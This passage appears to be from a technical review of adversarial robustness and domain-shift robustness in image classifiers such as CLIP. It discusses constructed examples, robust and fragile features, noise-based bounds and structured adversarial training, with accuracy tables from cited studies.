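The two sets of images don't overlap, so a classifier's answers on every sketch could change without affecting its answers on images close to a photograph, and vice versa. Good results on one set therefore guarantee nothing about the other. This argument assumes that each answer can change independently, but a real network uses the same weights for both kinds of image. Training on one kind may well affect results on the other, and only experiments can show how much.

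Some of the benefit of adversarial training does carry over to other kinds of images. Common corruptions such as blur also lie far from clean images, yet *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that adversarial training with a well-chosen perturbation budget improves accuracy on them. FARE learned its resistance to attack from photographs, and almost all of that resistance carried over to sketches.

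Average accuracy can also miss errors very close to an image. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe flat slices through the space of images around a photograph. In most random slices, the border between two predicted classes is far from the photograph, but in a few special directions it is very close.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) covers the cases between random noise and a worst-case attack. It proves that when the border between classes curves little, an attacker restricted to $m$ random directions out of $d$ needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the smallest harmful one. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor is about 388 for random noise and 39 for an attacker with 100 directions. People who collect a set of sketches don't search for the harmful directions, so a model can do well on the set and still have an error very close to every image in it.

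### A constructed example

Suppose every image belongs to class +1 or −1, written $y$, and consists of four kinds of value:

- 10,000 texture values, each 0.01$y$ in photographs and 0 in sketches
- 10,000 line values, each 0 in photographs and 0.01$y$ in sketches
- one colour value, which in photographs is 2$y$ for 90% of images and −2$y$ for the rest, and in sketches is 0
- one shape value, which is 2$y$ for 90% of images and −2$y$ for the rest in both domains

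The attacker may change every value by up to 0.02. Every photograph differs from every sketch by 2 in the colour value alone, which is 100 times the attacker's limit. Each classifier adds up the values it uses and outputs the sign of the sum, or guesses if the sum is zero.

| Values used | Photographs | Sketches | Attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Texture and line | 100% | 100% | 0% |
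| Colour | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |

For a photograph of class +1, the texture values add up to 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The attacker lowers each value to −0.01, which changes the sum to −100 and makes the classifier's answer wrong. In a sketch, the texture values are all zero, so the texture classifier does no better than chance.

Adding the line values fixes the error on sketches, where the sum is now 100, but it doesn't help with attacked photographs. Their texture values still add up to −100, and the attacker can also lower each line value from 0 to −0.02, which contributes another −200. The total is −300, so the attack now succeeds by a wider margin.

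The colour classifier is right on 90% of photographs. The attacker can only reduce a value of 2 to 1.98, which doesn't change its sign, so accuracy stays at 90% under attack. In sketches the colour value is zero, so the classifier is right only at chance level. The shape value is equally hard to attack and is also present in sketches, so a classifier that uses it is right on 90% of both photographs and sketches, with or without an attack.

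Training on more varied images may resemble the step from the first row to the second, and adversarial training on photographs alone may resemble the step from the first to the third. Only the shape classifier improves on the texture classifier in both kinds of robustness, but it loses ten points on ordinary photographs. The example shows that all these combinations are possible, but not how common they are in real networks.

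### Useful features can be fragile

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved a limit for a similar example. Their images have one strong value, which is right with probability $p$, and many noisy weak values that average $\eta y$. The attacker may change each value by at least 2η. Any classifier with an error rate of δ on clean images then satisfies

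$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p$ = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean images can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The attacker can shift the weak values so that an image looks like a natural image of the other class whose strong value is wrong. A classifier that labels such natural images correctly must mislabel the attacked one, however much data it is trained on.

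Tsipras and colleagues also proved that an ordinary linear classifier trained on this data has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, both accuracies are $p$. They measured a similar pattern on MNIST's handwritten digits, where a linear classifier that used only the pixels most strongly related to the label was fairly robust without adversarial training. Adding pixels more weakly related to the label raised its clean accuracy but made it easier to attack.

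Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended the idea to deep networks. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robustly useful if it remains so under attack:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

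In the constructed example, the texture value scores 1 on clean photographs and −1 under attack, so it is useful but not robust. The colour value scores 0.8 on clean photographs and 0.79 under attack, so it is both useful and robust.

To test whether real networks learn from fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

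In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

Ilyas and colleagues point out that an ordinary loss does not distinguish robust features from fragile ones, so training uses whatever helps to predict the label. The definitions of these features also do not refer to other domains. Some fragile features may be useful only in photographs, like the texture values, but a model may also learn others that work in sketches, like the line values. This could explain why CLIP recognises so many drawings but still scores almost zero under a white-box attack, though that is a conjecture because these experiments used ordinary classifiers.

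### Objections to the feature explanation

Adversarial examples also have causes other than fragile features, and Ilyas and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often an attack exploits a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights and checked whether images that fooled the original also changed the copies' average output. If that output barely changed, the attack had probably exploited a bug.

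Counting changes of less than a tenth of the usual difference between two classes as bugs, they found these shares among successful attacks on an ordinarily trained network:

| Budget | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bugs | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

Most tests of CLIP use the smaller budgets. If CLIP behaves similarly, which results from a CIFAR-10 network alone can't establish, a defence could do well at 1/255 mainly by removing bugs. Crawford and colleagues found a training method, sharpness-aware minimisation, that seems to do this. It searches for weights whose loss barely rises when the weights change slightly. It raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs to 27.8%. But the smallest perturbation that manipulated features shared by all the copies stayed at about 3/255, compared with 13/255 after adversarial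 training.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that fragile features are less useful than they seem. They built CIFAR-10 images with only the fragile features of an ordinary classifier, and others with only robust features. They then trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by contrastive learning, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. In the worst of the four cases, training on robust features gave 0.791 of the accuracy achieved by training on natural images, and training on fragile features gave 0.307.

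Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one training method. CLIP also uses contrastive learning, but between images and texts, so it may not rely on the same fragile features as an ordinary classifier. The RoZ results fit this view, since perturbations made on a standard ResNet-152 did more damage to a standard ResNet-50 than to CLIP's ResNet-50. CLIP could still have fragile features of its own. Li and colleagues extracted such features from networks trained without labels, and these also failed to carry over to other training methods.

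The division into robust and fragile features may also be too simple. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features respond to small patterns entangled with meaningful, robust ones, which would make the fragile features hard to remove by filtering the training images. Ilyas and colleagues had tried such filtering, keeping only the features that an adversarially trained network used, and reported that ordinary training on the filtered images produced a robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the test, the resulting classifier scored 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training reached 61.6%.

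A drop in clean accuracy after adversarial training also doesn't prove that a conflict like the one in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem exists in real images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) constructs a problem in which a single classifier achieves the best possible accuracy both with and without an attack. Adversarial training on a limited sample still lowers clean accuracy in this problem, because it needs more data. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports the view that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't inherent. ΔCLIP did well both on clean images and under attack, which is some evidence for this view.

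### What the training objective penalises

CLIP's contrastive loss compares the images and texts in a batch, but it has no term for how much an embedding changes when the pixels change slightly. Adding sketches to the training data helps the model learn how sketches look, much as the line values help the classifier in the example, but it doesn't directly train the model to be less sensitive to small changes around each image.

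This follows from the formula, but its effect on a trained network has to be measured. The three CLIP ResNets in RoZ fit the argument, since the larger ones recognised more renditions but did no better under white-box attack. But those networks differ in size rather than in the variety of their training data. A cleaner test would be to attack two CLIP models trained on equally many images, one with drawings and one without. The LAION experiments produced such a pair, but compared the models on unaltered images.

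Adversarial training penalises sensitivity only around its training images. FARE, for example, trains the new encoder to match the original CLIP's embeddings, so a perfect match would reproduce the original labels, including the wrong ones. Its accuracy hardly changed on sketches but fell by more than half on satellite images, where training did not keep the new encoder close to the original. Staying close to the original therefore tends to preserve CLIP's strengths and weaknesses, at least on images similar to those used for fine-tuning.

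The text embeddings matter in the same way. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *TIMA* that when LAAT spreads the embeddings of class names apart, it damages the similarities CLIP had learned between related classes, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks. They attribute LAAT's lower accuracy on clean images to this damage. Their own method also spreads the embeddings apart, but penalises departures from the original CLIP's predictions. They report some robustness at 1/255 even after training only on clean images, so a wider separation between classes may help a little without adversarial examples.

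Alhamoud and colleagues found that adversarial training did not improve accuracy on unseen domains, though it could plausibly have helped by making a network rely more on shape than on texture. They contrast this with earlier studies of transfer learning, in which adversarially trained networks did better on new tasks after being fine-tuned on the new data. Adversarial training may therefore produce features that are a better starting point for fine-tuning but no better for immediate use in a new domain.

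### Random noise and small natural changes

The two kinds of robustness are most closely linked when the shift is random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a flat border at distance $d$ from an image. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the border matters, and it also has standard deviation σ. The error rate in noise is therefore $\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives

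$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

This is the certified radius of randomised smoothing in another form, with $\mu=1-p_A$. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so typical noise has a length of $0.1\times\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or 5.54. A perturbation less than one-twentieth as long can therefore fool a classifier that errs on only 1% of noisy images.

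The formula is exact for flat borders. Ford and colleagues tested it on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that most test images lay close to its prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted.

A related theorem holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its decision boundaries. If the classifier misclassifies a fraction μ (below one half) of the noisy versions of an image, then at least half of those versions lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. With σ = 0.1, the median distance to an error can reach 0.5 only if the error rate is below about one in 3.5 million. The theorem applies to attacks on noisy images, not clean ones. It proves that errors are close when the error rate in noise is high, but a low rate doesn't prove that they are far away.

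In experiments, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images, and training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to adversarial attack. Several defences that only masked their gradients did not improve accuracy on noisy images, so Ford and colleagues recommend testing new defences on such images, which takes little compute.

The link is weaker for other corruptions. At the most severe level of reduced contrast, the adversarially trained network scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. Fog also hurt the adversarially trained network. Both corruptions change the whole image in a coordinated way, unlike independent noise, and this may be why the link fails. The link did not always hold for noise either, since adversarial training on MNIST improved resistance to small perturbations but not accuracy in noise.

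Small natural changes fall somewhere in between. On neighbouring video frames, adversarial training brought effective robustness but not, on average, higher accuracy.

### Adversarial training with structured perturbations

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested whether adversarial training would help more with new domains if its perturbations looked more like a change of domain. Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for each image. But images in a domain often share a background or style, such as grass or snow, so they used a shared perturbation for all images in a domain.

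Their first method, MAT, learns up to 20 perturbations per domain and adds a weighted mixture of them to every image. The second, LDAT, uses one perturbation per domain and restricts it to simple patterns by writing it as the product of two thin matrices. The following accuracies on unseen domains come from DomainBed, with a ResNet-18 for the first four datasets and a small network for Colored MNIST:

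| Training | PACS | Office-Home | VLCS | NICO | Average of these four | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7% | 62.1% | 74.4% | 73.2% | 72.9% | 28.1% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 82.6% | 62.1% | 76.2% | 69.7% | 72.7% | 29.1% |
| MAT | 82.3% | 64.5% | 74.6% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 65.4% |
| LDAT | 82.6% | 61.0% | 75.3% | 74.4% | 73.3% | 52.5% |

On the first four datasets, MAT gained one point over ordinary training and LDAT gained less than half a point. These gains are small compared with the variation between runs, which was about two points for MAT on Office-Home. Ordinary adversarial training didn't help on average.

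The large improvement is on Colored MNIST, a toy dataset in which the colour of a digit is a misleading clue to its class. For this dataset, Wang and colleagues tuned the settings on the test domain, which favours methods with more settings. They also searched over perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 100, which is practically unlimited for such small images. The result suggests that training against large, shared changes can stop a network from relying on colour, but it has little to do with imperceptible attacks.

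Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a linear classifier with one reliable feature and one misleading background feature. Under a stated condition, a lower bound on the classifier's reliance on the background no longer keeps rising as the background becomes a stronger clue in training. This doesn't prove that the reliance itself stays low. The condition also holds only if the perturbation is at least about 80% as large as the background feature, so the theorem doesn't cover small perturbations. For real images, the evidence that structured perturbations help comes from the DomainBed scores, which measure accuracy on unaltered images and don't show whether MAT or LDAT makes a network harder to attack.
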